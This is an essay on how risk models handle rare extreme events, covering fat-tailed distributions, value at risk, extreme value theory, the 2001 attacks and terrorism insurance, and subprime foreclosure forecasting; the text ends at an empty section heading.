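# What the shocks of 2001, 2008 and 2020 show about risk models, and how to plan for rare AI disasters

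## How risk models treat rare events

A risk model is a calculation that attaches probabilities to possible losses. Banks use such models to decide how much capital to hold, insurers to set premiums, and governments to choose which emergencies to prepare for. The attacks of 11 September 2001, the collapse of the American market in subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) in 2007 and 2008, and the COVID-19 pandemic damaged the reputation of these models. People often cite all three as proof that standard risk models leave out extreme events. They now make the same complaint about artificial intelligence, where the disasters that most worry experts have never happened. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what went wrong in each case.

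### The bell curve and the power law

A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. On a graph with outcomes along the bottom and likelihood as height, most of the area under the curve usually sits in a hump around the average. The thin stretches far out on either side are the tails. A tail event is an outcome in one of the tails. It is rare and usually has large effects.

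The best-known distribution is the bell curve, which statisticians call the normal or Gaussian distribution. It is fully determined by its average and its standard deviation (or "sigma"), which measures how widely outcomes spread around the average. The bell curve is prominent because of the central limit theorem, which Laplace worked out in 1810. By this theorem, the sum of a large number of independent random quantities of the same kind approximately follows a bell curve. Human height and measurement errors both fit the curve well.

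In a bell curve, outcomes become rarer at an accelerating rate the further they are from the average. *A focus on the exceptions that prove the rule* (2006), by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot and the derivatives trader Nassim Taleb, gives the odds. An outcome more than one standard deviation above the average occurs once in 6.3 tries. For more than two standard deviations the odds are once in 44, for more than three once in 740, and for more than six once in a billion. So an outcome beyond six standard deviations is about 1.4 million times rarer than one beyond three, though the threshold is only twice as far from the average.

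Many quantities do not behave like that. Their tails are fat, meaning that very large events, though rare, are far more likely than a bell curve implies. The standard example of a fat tail is the power law:

P(X > x) = C · x^(−α)

In words, the chance that the outcome X exceeds some size x is inversely proportional to x raised to the power α, the tail exponent. C is a constant that sets the scale. Every doubling of size divides the chance by the same factor, 2^α, no matter how large the event is. Mandelbrot and Taleb illustrate this with stylised odds for European wealth and an exponent of 2: one person in 62.5 has more than 1 million, one in 250 more than 2 million, and one in 1,000 more than 4 million. Each doubling of wealth divides the odds by four. The table below compares a bell curve with two power laws that have the same odds at three standard deviations, and shows how their odds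 differ for larger events.

| Size of event, in standard deviations | Bell curve | Power law, exponent 2 | Power law, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 740 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2,960 | 1 in 5,920 |
| 12 | 1 in 5.6 × 10³² | 1 in 11,840 | 1 in 47,360 |

A low exponent also makes the ordinary summary statistics unreliable. *Tails of the unexpected* (Haldane and Nelson, 2012) points out that a power law has a well-defined average only if α is above 1, and a well-defined variance (the square of the standard deviation) only if α is above 2. Below those values, a single new observation can outweigh all the earlier ones. Mandelbrot and Taleb imagine adding one person to a stadium of 1,000 people. The heaviest person imaginable would make up perhaps half a per cent of the total weight, but Bill Gates would hold nearly all of the total wealth.

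### Counting large days on the stock market

Share prices are the usual test case because there are tens of thousands of trading days to count. Mandelbrot and the journalist Richard Hudson studied the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, from 1916 to 2003. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stock markets move logically*, they counted 1,001 days with a move of more than 3.4%, while a bell curve implies 58. They also counted 48 days with a move of more than 7%, which a bell curve implies should happen once in 300,000 years.

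The economist Javier Estrada found a smaller excess of extreme days, according to the investment writer Larry Swedroe. Over 29,190 trading days of the same index, a bell curve implies 39 days beyond three standard deviations on each side, and Estrada found about six times as many. His count is hard to reconcile with Mandelbrot and Hudson's. It covers more years and uses a slightly lower threshold, around 3.2%, so it should include more days than theirs, but it includes fewer than half as many. A cautious estimate is that moves of this size are about six times as common as a bell curve implies, rather than seventeen times.

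Very large market moves happen far more often than a bell curve implies. CFA Institute's *Fact File* (2012) counts the days between January 1950 and July 2012 on which the S&P 500, a broad American stock index, moved by five standard deviations or more. There were 0.68 a year on average, or about 43 in all, whereas a bell curve implies about 0.01 for the whole period. The crash of 19 October 1987 was a move of nearly 21 standard deviations. Figures that extreme, like the "25-standard-deviation" moves that Goldman Sachs's finance chief described in 2007, are evidence against the bell curve rather than of bad luck.

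Of those 43 days, 24 fell in just two years, 1987 and 2008. Daily returns may follow a bell curve whose width changes, narrow in calm years and wide in panics, so that the tails look fat only when the years are pooled. *Two-sample tests for principal eigenvalues and eigenvectors in high-dimensional elliptical factor models* (2026) contains a partial check of this explanation. For 200 stocks from the S&P 500, the paper rescales each stock's daily returns separately for every year, which removes the difference between calm years and violent ones. Returns beyond four standard deviations still made up 0.424% of the total, nearly seventy times the 0.006% expected from a bell curve. Volatility also changes within a year, so the explanation could still be right. But even if it is, a single bell curve fitted to a decade of prices will get the tail badly wrong.

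A normal curve underestimates the risk of a crash even when it is fitted to data that include one. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits a normal curve to the Dow's daily returns from 2015 to 2022, which include the pandemic crash of March 2020. The fitted curve has an average of 0.031% and a standard deviation of 1.187%. It implies that a one-day fall of 10% happens about once in 2.74 × 10¹⁴ years, which is roughly 20,000 times the age of the universe.

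A curve with a power-law tail does much better. *Retained hidden excess generates memory in price-limited markets* (2026) fits one to 13 major stock indices between 1990 and June 2026. The exponents range from 2.41 to 3.99 and average 3.15, so a daily move twice as large is roughly five to sixteen times rarer, depending on the index. The power law is also only approximate. *Asymmetry in Distributions of Accumulated Gains and Losses in Stock Returns* (2025), which covers the S&P 500 from 1980 to 2024, reports that losses have far heavier tails than gains and that the power law fits considerably worse as returns accumulate over several days.

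Haldane and Nelson, then economists at the Bank of England, attribute fat tails to interaction. The central limit theorem requires the many small causes to be independent of one another, and in a market they are not. Falling prices force people who have borrowed to sell, and their sales push prices down further. Depositors queue outside a bank because other depositors are queuing. Fat tails also appear in slower-moving series. A bell curve implies a three-sigma fall in national output about once in 800 years, but the historical record has one roughly every century. For share prices, the bell curve implies one every 64 years, but the record has one every 8. By their estimate, an insurer who used a bell curve to price cover against four-sigma economic or financial events would charge a premium around a hundred times too low.

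### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks usually set limits using a single figure rather than a whole distribution. Since the 1990s, when JP Morgan developed the measure, that figure has usually been value at risk, the loss that actual losses should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a portfolio has a ten-day 99% value at risk of $3 million, the model gives a 1% chance of losing more than $3 million over the next ten days.

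The figure marks where the worst 1% of cases begins but doesn't show how bad those cases can be. Haldane and Nelson give the example of a trader with a $10 million limit, who could build a portfolio with a 1% chance of losing $1 billion and still be within the limit. The table compares such a portfolio with a safer one. Its numbers are invented, except for the $10 million limit and the $1 billion loss.

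| Loss over the period, in millions of dollars | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| In 95 cases out of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| In 4 cases out of 100 | 10 | 10 |
| In 1 case out of 100 | 12 | 1,000 |
| 99% value at risk | 10 | 10 |
| 99% expected shortfall | 12 | 1,000 |

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the cases worse than the value at risk. Each portfolio here has only one such case, so its expected shortfall is that loss, and the two portfolios no longer look alike. After the losses of 2008, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in calculating the capital that banks must hold against trading losses. *The market risk framework* (2019), published by the committee, gives insufficient measurement of tail risk as a reason for the change.

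Switching from value at risk to expected shortfall matters more when the tail is fatter. On a bell curve centred on zero, the 99% expected shortfall is only about 15% larger than the 99% value at risk, so a bank that assumes a bell curve will see little difference between them. With a power-law tail, the ratio is α/(α − 1), where α is the tail exponent. The ratio is 1.5 when the exponent is 3 and 2 when it is 2, and it grows without limit as the exponent falls towards 1. Haldane and Nelson calculated both measures for a portfolio of the world's shares, using data back to 1693. The 99% value at risk was $6 trillion with a bell curve and $7.8 trillion with the actual data, while the average loss within the worst 1% was $18.4 trillion.

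In May 2012, JP Morgan announced losses of $2 billion on a portfolio of corporate credit. The portfolio's 95% value at risk in the first quarter had been $67 million. The measure allows for a worse result one time in twenty, so the loss does not by itself prove the figure wrong, but nobody could have guessed from $67 million that a $2 billion loss was possible.

Expected shortfall is also limited, because it only reflects losses that someone has included in the calculation. If nobody had thought of the billion-dollar loss in portfolio B, B would look no more dangerous than A on either measure.

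### Estimating the tail from the largest losses

If the trouble lies in the tail, one remedy is to stop fitting the whole curve and study the tail by itself. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the chance of very large events from the largest ones observed, does this. In its most common method, peaks over a threshold, the analyst picks a high threshold u, ignores every loss below it, and fits a curve to what remains. A theorem justifies the procedure: for a very wide class of distributions, the part above a high enough threshold takes one of a small family of shapes, whatever the middle looks like. When the tail is fat the shape is a power law, and for any loss x larger than u

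P(X > x) ≈ P(X > u) · (x/u)^(−α)

The first factor on the right comes from counting how often past losses exceeded u, and the exponent comes from how quickly losses above u become rarer as they increase in size. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (Kiriliouk and Zhou, 2024) estimates the exponent for 15,605 daily returns of the S&P 500 from 1961 to 2022. It plots the size of the largest losses against their rarity on logarithmic scales, where a power law appears as a straight line whose slope gives α. The estimate was 2.69 from the 50 largest losses and 2.85 from the 500 largest.

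Suppose losses exceed 3% on one trading day in 100. With an exponent of 2.85, the formula gives a loss above 20% on about one day in 22,000, or once in roughly 90 years. With an exponent of 2.69, it gives one in about 66 years. A long-lived investor should therefore expect to see a 20% fall in a day, which a bell curve would rule out. But the estimate changed by about a quarter just because the analyst used 50 losses instead of 500.

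Extreme days arrive in bunches, of roughly four to six by Kiriliouk and Zhou's estimate, so the 50 largest losses hold much less independent information than 50 separate accidents would. Kiriliouk and Zhou tried discarding large losses that came close to larger ones, but even when they cleared a whole trading month around each loss they kept, the remaining losses still clustered. The formula also assumes that the future comes from the same process as the past. It can extrapolate from a record of 5% and 10% falls to a 20% fall, but it can't extrapolate to an event when there is no record of smaller events of the same kind.

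Banks also use a cruder tool, the stress test, which calculates the losses that a chosen bad scenario would cause. It doesn't require a probability, but much depends on who picks the scenario. Mandelbrot and Taleb complained that banks usually picked the worst case in their records, so before October 1987 no stress test would have allowed for a one-day fall of 22%. They proposed extrapolating from smaller falls to larger ones and including them all in the test. If a 5% fall comes every two years and the exponent is 2, a 10% fall should come every eight years and a 15% fall every 18 (their article prints 16, apparently a slip).

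### When there is no distribution to estimate

All of these methods assume that a distribution exists and that enough data would reveal it. The economist Frank Knight (1921) doubted this for most business decisions. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, he used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique". Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty when nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.

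Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty holds even though people can put a number on anything, because it concerns where the number came from and whether anybody could check it. Knight himself wrote that a person facing a single decision turns an opinion into odds and then feels about those odds as about any others. An analyst can compare a 99% value at risk for the S&P 500 with thousands of later trading days, but there is no comparable record for checking the estimated chance that a particular new technology causes a catastrophe.

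In *The future of risk and insurability in the era of systemic disruption*, Spitz and Desbiey split Knight's second category in two. In what they call plain uncertainty, people know which outcomes are possible but not the odds. Their examples are a recession within five years and another global pandemic. In deep uncertainty, where they place the effects of AI on society, people cannot list the outcomes or cannot agree on them. The split is useful, although a single subject can fall into both categories. Some AI accidents are easy to describe but hard to give odds for, and there may be others that nobody has described.

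Possibilities of that last sort are unknown unknowns. Nobody has listed them, so no model gives them a probability. Knight had already mentioned occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that one could hardly call them errors of judgement. The phrase became famous in early 2002, when the American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld used it at a press briefing. In *Known and Unknown*, he contrasts unknown unknowns with known unknowns, which are gaps in knowledge that people are aware of, such as the exact state of another country's weapons programme. He recalls meeting a variant of the idea in the late 1990s, on a commission studying missile threats. Its members worried that when some intelligence officials had no information about an activity, they concluded that it was not happening.

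People use the related term "black swan" loosely. Taleb gives it three conditions in the prologue to *The Black Swan*. The event lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. Its impact is extreme. Afterwards, people invent explanations that make it look predictable, which is close to what psychologists call hindsight bias. Taleb adds in a footnote that no event is a black swan for everybody. The attacks of 11 September were one for the victims but not for the perpetrators, who had planned them.

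A tail event therefore need not be a black swan. A 10% fall in share prices would shock someone who models price changes with a bell curve, but someone who uses a power law with an exponent of 3 would consider it unpleasant but ordinary. Whether an event was a black swan depends on whose expectations we mean. Rumsfeld calls 11 September perhaps the most horrific unknown unknown that America has experienced. This is a claim about what American officials had imagined beforehand, and we can check it against the records.

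### Four ways to miss a shock

When a disaster surprises people, the fault may lie in the mathematics, the list of scenarios, the weight someone gave to one of them, or something outside the model.

1. The model gives large events too little probability. It covers the right kind of event, but its tail is too thin, as with a bell curve and the crash of 1987. This is the failure that fatter-tailed curves and extreme value theory can repair.
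2. The scenario is not in the model. Either nobody thought of it, or somebody did and left it out, perhaps for want of data. A better curve is no help, since the curve describes something else.
3. The scenario is in the model but has too little weight. An analyst listed it and then gave it a very low probability or mild consequences. A stress test that includes a market fall but stops at the worst one on record has this fault.
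4. People foresee the event and nobody acts. The model may be perfectly good. Prevention costs money at once, and when it works there is nothing to see, which is why, as Taleb remarks in *On the Plumage of Birds*, few people reward it.

One shock can involve several of these, at different desks in the same institution. Telling them apart requires documents from before the event that show what the model contained, which figures its users saw, and who received which warning. A warning found afterwards is weaker evidence than it seems, unless it was specific enough to act on and stood out at the time from warnings of events that never happened.

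## The attacks of 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist network, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. A statistician could have expected an attack of that size without knowing how it would happen, and an official who foresaw suicide hijackings had no reason to tell the people who set insurance premiums. Rumsfeld did not distinguish between the attack's size, form and cost when he called the day an unknown unknown.

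### How likely an attack of that size was

The RAND-MIPT database of terrorism counts the destruction of the World Trade Center as one attack with 2,749 deaths. The next deadliest attack in it, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, killed about 500. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether so large a gap makes the 2001 attack a statistical freak. They took the 13,274 deadly attacks that the database records worldwide from 1968 to 2007 and applied a version of the peaks-over-threshold method:

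1. They removed the 2001 attack from the data, so that it could not raise the estimate of its own probability.
2. They chose a threshold and fitted a power law to the attacks above it. The best fit started at ten deaths.
3. They drew 13,274 attacks at random from the record, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some attacks came up several times and others not at all. Then they fitted the curve again. They did this 10,000 times, which showed how far the result depended on the few very large attacks that happened to be in the record.
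4. For each fitted curve they calculated the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 people or more, and they averaged the results.

The fitted exponent was 2.4 for the likelihood of an exact death toll, which makes it 1.4 for the chance of exceeding a given toll. Doubling the toll therefore makes an attack that exceeds it only about 2.6 times rarer. This tail is much fatter than that of share prices, and fat enough that the variance is undefined.

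The power-law estimate is easy to reproduce by hand. The chance that an attack with at least ten deaths reaches 2,749 is

(2,749 / 10)^(−1.4) ≈ 0.00038,

or about 1 in 2,600. The database has 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, so the expected number of attacks as large as the one in New York is 994 × 0.00038, or about 0.38. The chance of at least one is then

1 − e^(−0.38) ≈ 0.32.

The full procedure gave 30% with the threshold fixed at ten deaths and 35% when the computer chose a new threshold for each resample. Clauset and Woodard also tried two other fat-tailed curves, which eventually fall faster than a power law. The stretched exponential gave 19% and the log-normal 11%. They could not distinguish the three curves with statistical tests, so they reported a range of 11–35% and concluded that the attack's size was not an outlier.

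Nobody could have made exactly this estimate in 2001. Only 12% of the attacks in the database date from before 1998, and much of the later increase comes from Iraq and Afghanistan, where the large wars followed 11 September. Clauset and Woodard therefore repeated the calculation using only attacks from before 1998, and the estimate rose to 47.5%. This check is imperfect because the database recorded mainly international attacks in those years, and these have a fatter tail than domestic ones. Still, an analyst with the older records would have had no grounds for ruling out an attack that killed thousands.

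### The dispute over the threshold

The journal printed six replies, all under the title *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. The most damaging came from Reich and Porter (2013), who used the generalized Pareto distribution, the standard curve of extreme value theory. It includes the power law as a special case, but the fatness of its tail is estimated from the data. Their estimate depended almost entirely on where they started the tail.

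| Analysis | Curve | Threshold, in deaths | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset and Woodard | Power law | 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Clauset and Woodard | Power law | Chosen anew each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Clauset and Woodard | Stretched exponential | 10 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Clauset and Woodard | Log-normal | 10 | 11% | 6–17% |
| Reich and Porter | Generalized Pareto | 10 | 9% | 3–18% |
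| Reich and Porter | Generalized Pareto | 50 | 1% | 0–7% |
| Reich and Porter | Generalized Pareto | 100 | About 0% | 0–0.2% |

Reich and Porter used a standard diagnostic plot, which suggested that ten deaths was too low a starting point. They compared the problem to forecasting extreme rain in the southern United States, where most wet days come from thunderstorms but the worst floods come from tropical storms, so data on thunderstorms are of little use for predicting the extremes. They likewise doubted that the 853 attacks with more than ten deaths, only 33 of which had killed more than 100, were all comparable to the one in New York.

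Mohler (2013) found a related fault in the power law, which fits mid-sized bombings well but fits the 40 to 50 deadliest poorly, and those matter most here. When Mohler let the exponent change at 80 deaths, the estimated chance of a bombing as deadly as 11 September fell from 37% to about 4%. Clauset and Woodard's own checks show that their estimates also depend on such modelling choices. For attacks in developed countries, they got 3% with a threshold chosen by computer and 22.5% with one fixed at ten deaths.

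Clauset and Woodard (2013), in their *Rejoinder*, answered that a flexible curve can fit noise when only a few dozen attacks lie above the threshold. They preferred the power law partly because it was the only candidate with a published mechanism that would produce it. They also conceded that there is no settled statistical method for choosing the threshold, since raising it changes the amount of data as well as the fit.

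That concession weakens their range more than they acknowledged, because if no method can settle the threshold, the defensible estimates run from nearly zero to 35% or more. The intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the resampling method on artificial data where they knew the true probability. In two of six set-ups, its 90% intervals contained the true probability only 64% and 71% of the time.

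The near-zero estimates also have a weakness, because whether the tail looks thin depends partly on whether a massacre during a genocide counts as terrorism. The Global Terrorism Database, a broader collection, includes a massacre of 1,180 refugees in Rwanda in 1994 that RAND-MIPT leaves out. Under Reich and Porter's fit with a threshold of 100, only about one in several hundred thousand attacks above the threshold would kill that many people.

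All these calculations assume that attacks are independent and that the process producing them stays the same for forty years. Gill (2013) thought this plainly false, because terrorism in Western Europe had declined along with the groups behind it, while Eastern Europe had almost none until the Soviet Union collapsed. White (2013) illustrated the danger with assassinations of American presidents. A forecast based on past assassinations would have predicted none in the forty years after 1864, but there were three. In 1901, the same method would have predicted five over the rest of the twentieth century, but there was one. Terrorism is also harder to forecast than earthquakes because terrorists and governments can read a forecast and change their plans, as Schoenberg (2013) pointed out.

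Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September between 2012 and 2021. It was 4–12% with about 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000 a year (the level of 2007), and 64–94% with 10,000 a year. No single attack in that decade killed 2,749 people, unless the Islamic State's killing of thousands of Yazidis across many villages around Sinjar in August 2014 counts as one attack. If it does not, the outcome still barely favours one curve over another, because in the middle scenario the three curves gave a 54–81% chance of a decade without such an attack.

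Judging by the statistics, an attack several times larger than any before it was a realistic possibility, but nobody could have reliably estimated its probability.

### Warnings that aircraft could be weapons

The 9/11 Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the attacks, collected the earlier warnings in *Foresight-and Hindsight*, chapter 11 of its 2004 report. In 1994 Algerian hijackers seized an airliner. They probably meant to destroy it over Paris, though they may have planned to fly it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 a man involved in a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 American intelligence agencies heard that a Libyan group wanted to fly a plane into the World Trade Center. A month later they circulated a report of a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives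 into an American city. They could not confirm either report.

Some officials worked out scenarios in which terrorists used aircraft as weapons. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to set the rules for using force, and no procedure existed for asking. The exercise ended without a solution. At NORAD, the military command that defends North American airspace, someone proposed an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. The planners dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea.

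In August 1999, security analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, came closer than anyone else to anticipating the attacks when they listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the things bin Laden might attempt. They judged it unlikely because they assumed he would hijack a plane to bargain for the release of prisoners, which he could not do in a suicide attack.

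Some people in the American government had foreseen this form of attack, though it was an unknown unknown to many others. The aviation analysts had the right scenario but gave it too little weight because they were wrong about the motive. Better statistical modelling of extreme events would not have corrected that error.

### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, had already explained how a government can hold good evidence of an attack and still be surprised by it. Her book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* separates signals, information that points to the coming attack, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or contradictory information around them. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) sums up her explanation of Pearl Harbor as a failure to see the signals amid the noise. The Commission opened its chapter with her remark that it is "much easier after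 the event to sort the relevant from the irrelevant ...".

US officials had to sort through many reports of threats in 2001. According to "The System Was Blinking Red", chapter 8 of the 9/11 Commission's report, the president's daily intelligence briefings carried more than 40 articles related to bin Laden between January and 10 September. On 24 May alone, officials were dealing with alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and a possible cell in Canada. Reports in June and July pointed mostly to Saudi Arabia, Israel and the Gulf states. The 6 August article, "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", was the 36th that year on bin Laden or al-Qaeda and the first about an attack inside the United States. It mentioned hijacking, but as a way to free a prisoner. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, told the Commission that a warning of a suicide hijacking would have been one speculative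 theory among tens or even hundreds of thousands of threats.

The 9/11 Commission did not accept noise as a full explanation. After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies had developed a routine for avoiding surprise attacks, in which analysts imagine how an enemy might attack, work out what signs would come first, look for those signs, and prepare defences against the most dangerous possibilities. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never applied this routine to attacks using aircraft. The Commission believed that if it had, its analysts would soon have noticed that al-Qaeda lacked anyone willing to die who could fly a large jet, and that flight training was therefore the sign to watch for.

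In July 2001 an FBI report from Arizona described possible terrorists taking an interest in aircraft training. In August the bureau arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour at a flight school in Minnesota had aroused suspicion. CIA staff briefed their director on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Nobody had listed flight training as a warning sign, so the news did not change the warnings the agencies issued.

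This routine is a good answer to the problem of noise, because people with a list of signs drawn up in advance know which reports to look at. But it partly relies on hindsight. The Commission knew which scenario deserved the full routine, while an analyst in 1999 would have had to carry it out for every scenario that looked equally plausible, including truck bombs and chemical weapons.

### Four kinds of failure

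The Commission concluded that the government had failed in imagination, policy, capabilities and management. By a failure of imagination, it meant that leaders had not grasped how many people al-Qaeda might kill, or how soon, rather than that nobody had thought of using aircraft. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before that day, and many officials saw them as a nastier version of a familiar nuisance. A week before the attacks, Clarke wrote a note meant to shock his superiors, but even he asked them to imagine hundreds of dead rather than thousands. These officials treated the worst case on record as roughly the worst case possible, much like the bankers whose stress tests stopped at the largest past fall in share prices.

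This view of the threat shaped policy. Both the Clinton and Bush administrations considered an invasion of Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda had its bases, practically inconceivable, and officials never formally discussed one. The US government warned the Taliban, who ruled most of the country, four times that it would hold them responsible for attacks by bin Laden. Yet it did not retaliate after al-Qaeda bombed the American warship *Cole* in October 2000. In the Commission's view, a major effort is hardest to mount while a problem still seems minor.

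The failure of capabilities was that government bodies lacked the means to deal with such an attack. NORAD's defences focused on planes arriving from abroad. The aviation regulator had not strengthened cockpit doors or trained crews for hijackers who wanted to crash the plane, and the FBI could not combine what its agents around the country knew.

Management failed because nobody was responsible for combining the information that different agencies held. By March 2000 the CIA had information that Nawaf al-Hazmi, later one of the hijackers, had flown to Los Angeles, but it neither put him on a watchlist nor told the FBI. In December 1998 the CIA's director, George Tenet, had written in a memorandum that "We are at war" with al-Qaeda. The head of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, thought the memorandum applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was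 meant for other agencies.

Better use of the warnings might not have stopped the attacks. Clarke admitted that his policy advice would not have done so even if the government had acted on it at once. The Commission also doubted that watchlists alone would have been enough, since al-Qaeda had replaced other operatives who failed to enter the country. The record does show that officials had imagined the method and that no agency had the job of preparing for it.

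### The price of terrorism insurance

Gill noted that deaths are a poor measure of an attack's effects. They are an equally poor guide to what insurers pay, which depends heavily on the buildings and businesses the attack destroys. Hemenway recalls in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (2026) that a standard commercial policy covered terrorism before September 2001. This cover came with fire and explosion cover, and American insurers generally did not charge separately for it. Premiums reflected past losses, very few of which came from terrorism.

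The attacks cost insurers roughly $32 billion at the time, about twice as much as Hurricane Andrew, the previous record. Insurers had treated property, lost business, injured workers, aircraft and lives as largely separate risks, but the attacks led to claims for all of them at once. Insurers had models of fires and storms, but neither included terrorism on this scale. Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owned a large reinsurer, told shareholders that it had overlooked or dismissed the possibility of large-scale terrorism losses when setting prices.

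A rough calculation shows how hard it would have been to set a fair price. Clauset and Woodard's power-law estimate, a 30% chance over forty years, is about 0.9% a year. Multiplying that by $32 billion gives an expected cost of about $280 million a year. The log-normal curve gives about $90 million. Both figures assume that every such attack costs the same as the one in 2001. With a tail exponent of 1.4, however, attacks at least as large as that one would average 3.5 times its size (1.4 divided by 0.4). If cost rises in proportion to deaths, the power-law figure becomes about $1 billion, and most of the premium would pay for attacks larger than any that has happened. Reich and Porter's highest threshold would make the premium almost nothing. These figures also apply a worldwide probability to American losses, so they are best read as a measure of how much the estimates disagree.

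Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, bore about two-thirds of the loss. Most reinsurers excluded terrorism when their contracts came up for renewal at the start of 2002. Insurers could not carry the risk alone, so they asked state regulators to let them exclude it too, and most states agreed. Owners of large buildings then struggled to find terrorism cover, which lenders often required.

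Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover. In return, the government pays part of any very large loss. Under the current terms, the government pays only if the Treasury certifies the attack as terrorism and insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million. Each insurer first bears losses up to 20% of its premiums from the previous year in the relevant lines of business. The government then pays 80% of the rest and the insurer 20%, up to a programme-wide limit of $100 billion a year. For example, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums and a $700 million loss would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government would pay the other $400 million.

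Insurers now charge for terrorism cover, but the government charges them nothing in advance for its share of the losses. It recovers some or all of its payments afterwards through a surcharge on policyholders, so nobody has to estimate the probability of the largest attacks.

Congress designed the programme to last three years and has kept extending it, most recently to the end of 2027. The House of Representatives passed another extension by 373 votes to 15, according to Recamara (2026), in *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*. The Senate passed its own version on 28 September 2026. Both versions would add seven years, but they differ on key thresholds, as Rosanes reports in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (2026). On 5 October the House was holding the Senate's bill and had not sent it to a committee, according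 to the legislation tracker LegiList (2026), in its entry for the *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026*.

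## House-price forecasts before the subprime crisis

In 2005, analysts of American mortgages had detailed data on individual loans, whereas before 11 September 2001 nobody had a record of attacks on that scale. Nearly all of the loan data, however, came from years when house prices were rising. The analysts estimated fairly accurately how much investors would lose if prices fell, but most of them thought a large fall very unlikely.

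### Why subprime losses depend on house prices

Subprime borrowers had weak credit, and during the boom many of them made almost no down payment. Many lenders did not check the borrowers' incomes. Banks pooled the loans and sold investors securities that paid out as the borrowers repaid.

Suppose someone buys a house for $200,000 with a loan of $190,000 and then loses their job. If the house is worth $220,000, the owner can sell it, repay the loan and have some money left after selling costs. If it is worth $180,000, a sale won't cover the debt, and no other lender will refinance the loan. The owner stops paying and the lender forecloses, seizing the house and selling it at a loss. Job losses, divorces and illnesses affect borrowers separately, so they average out over a pool of thousands of loans, but a national fall in prices affects all the borrowers at once.

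The link between house prices and missed payments was visible before the crash. In April 2006, analysts at JPMorgan compared subprime loans made in 2003 across cities. Borrowers were behind on 2% of the loans in Bakersfield, California, where house prices had since risen by 88%, and on 20% in Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen by 6%.

In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), Foote, Gerardi and Willen examined 2.6 million foreclosures between 2007 and 2010. They found that only 12% of the borrowers had a higher payment when they first fell behind than when they took out the loan. This is evidence against a popular explanation of the crisis, which blames loans whose interest rate jumped after two years.

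### Splitting the forecast in two

In 2008, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, split the growth in foreclosures into two factors:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

Here f stands for foreclosures, p for house prices and t for time. The first factor, df/dp, measures how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, and the second, dp/dt, measures how fast prices change. Investors who expected few foreclosures must have misjudged at least one of these. An estimate of df/dp yields a conditional forecast, which predicts how foreclosures would change if prices changed by a given amount, but not how likely that price change is.

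Gerardi and colleagues tested whether an analyst at the start of 2005 could have estimated df/dp, the sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices. They fitted standard default models to data ending in 2004, then fed in the house prices that actually followed. The industry's loan data included little from before 1999 and almost no falling prices. Even so, the models predicted a sharp rise in defaults, though a smaller one than occurred.

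They also used property records from Massachusetts, where prices had slumped in the early 1990s. A model fitted to 2000–2004, when prices only rose, accounted for about 85% of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among people who had bought homes with subprime loans in 2004, and 63% among those who had bought in 2005. A model fitted to 1990–2004, which included the slump, did worse, accounting for a little over half of the foreclosures in the 2004 group and about a third in the 2005 group. The longer record probably made subprime buyers look safer than they were, because few people had bought homes with subprime loans in the early 1990s.

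The good result for 2000–2004 was also partly luck. Almost no homeowners in those years owed more than their house was worth, so the model had to extend a curve from owners with a little equity to owners with negative equity. The economist Nicholas Souleles pointed out in a published comment that an analyst could not have known beforehand which curve shape would work.

### The "meltdown" scenario

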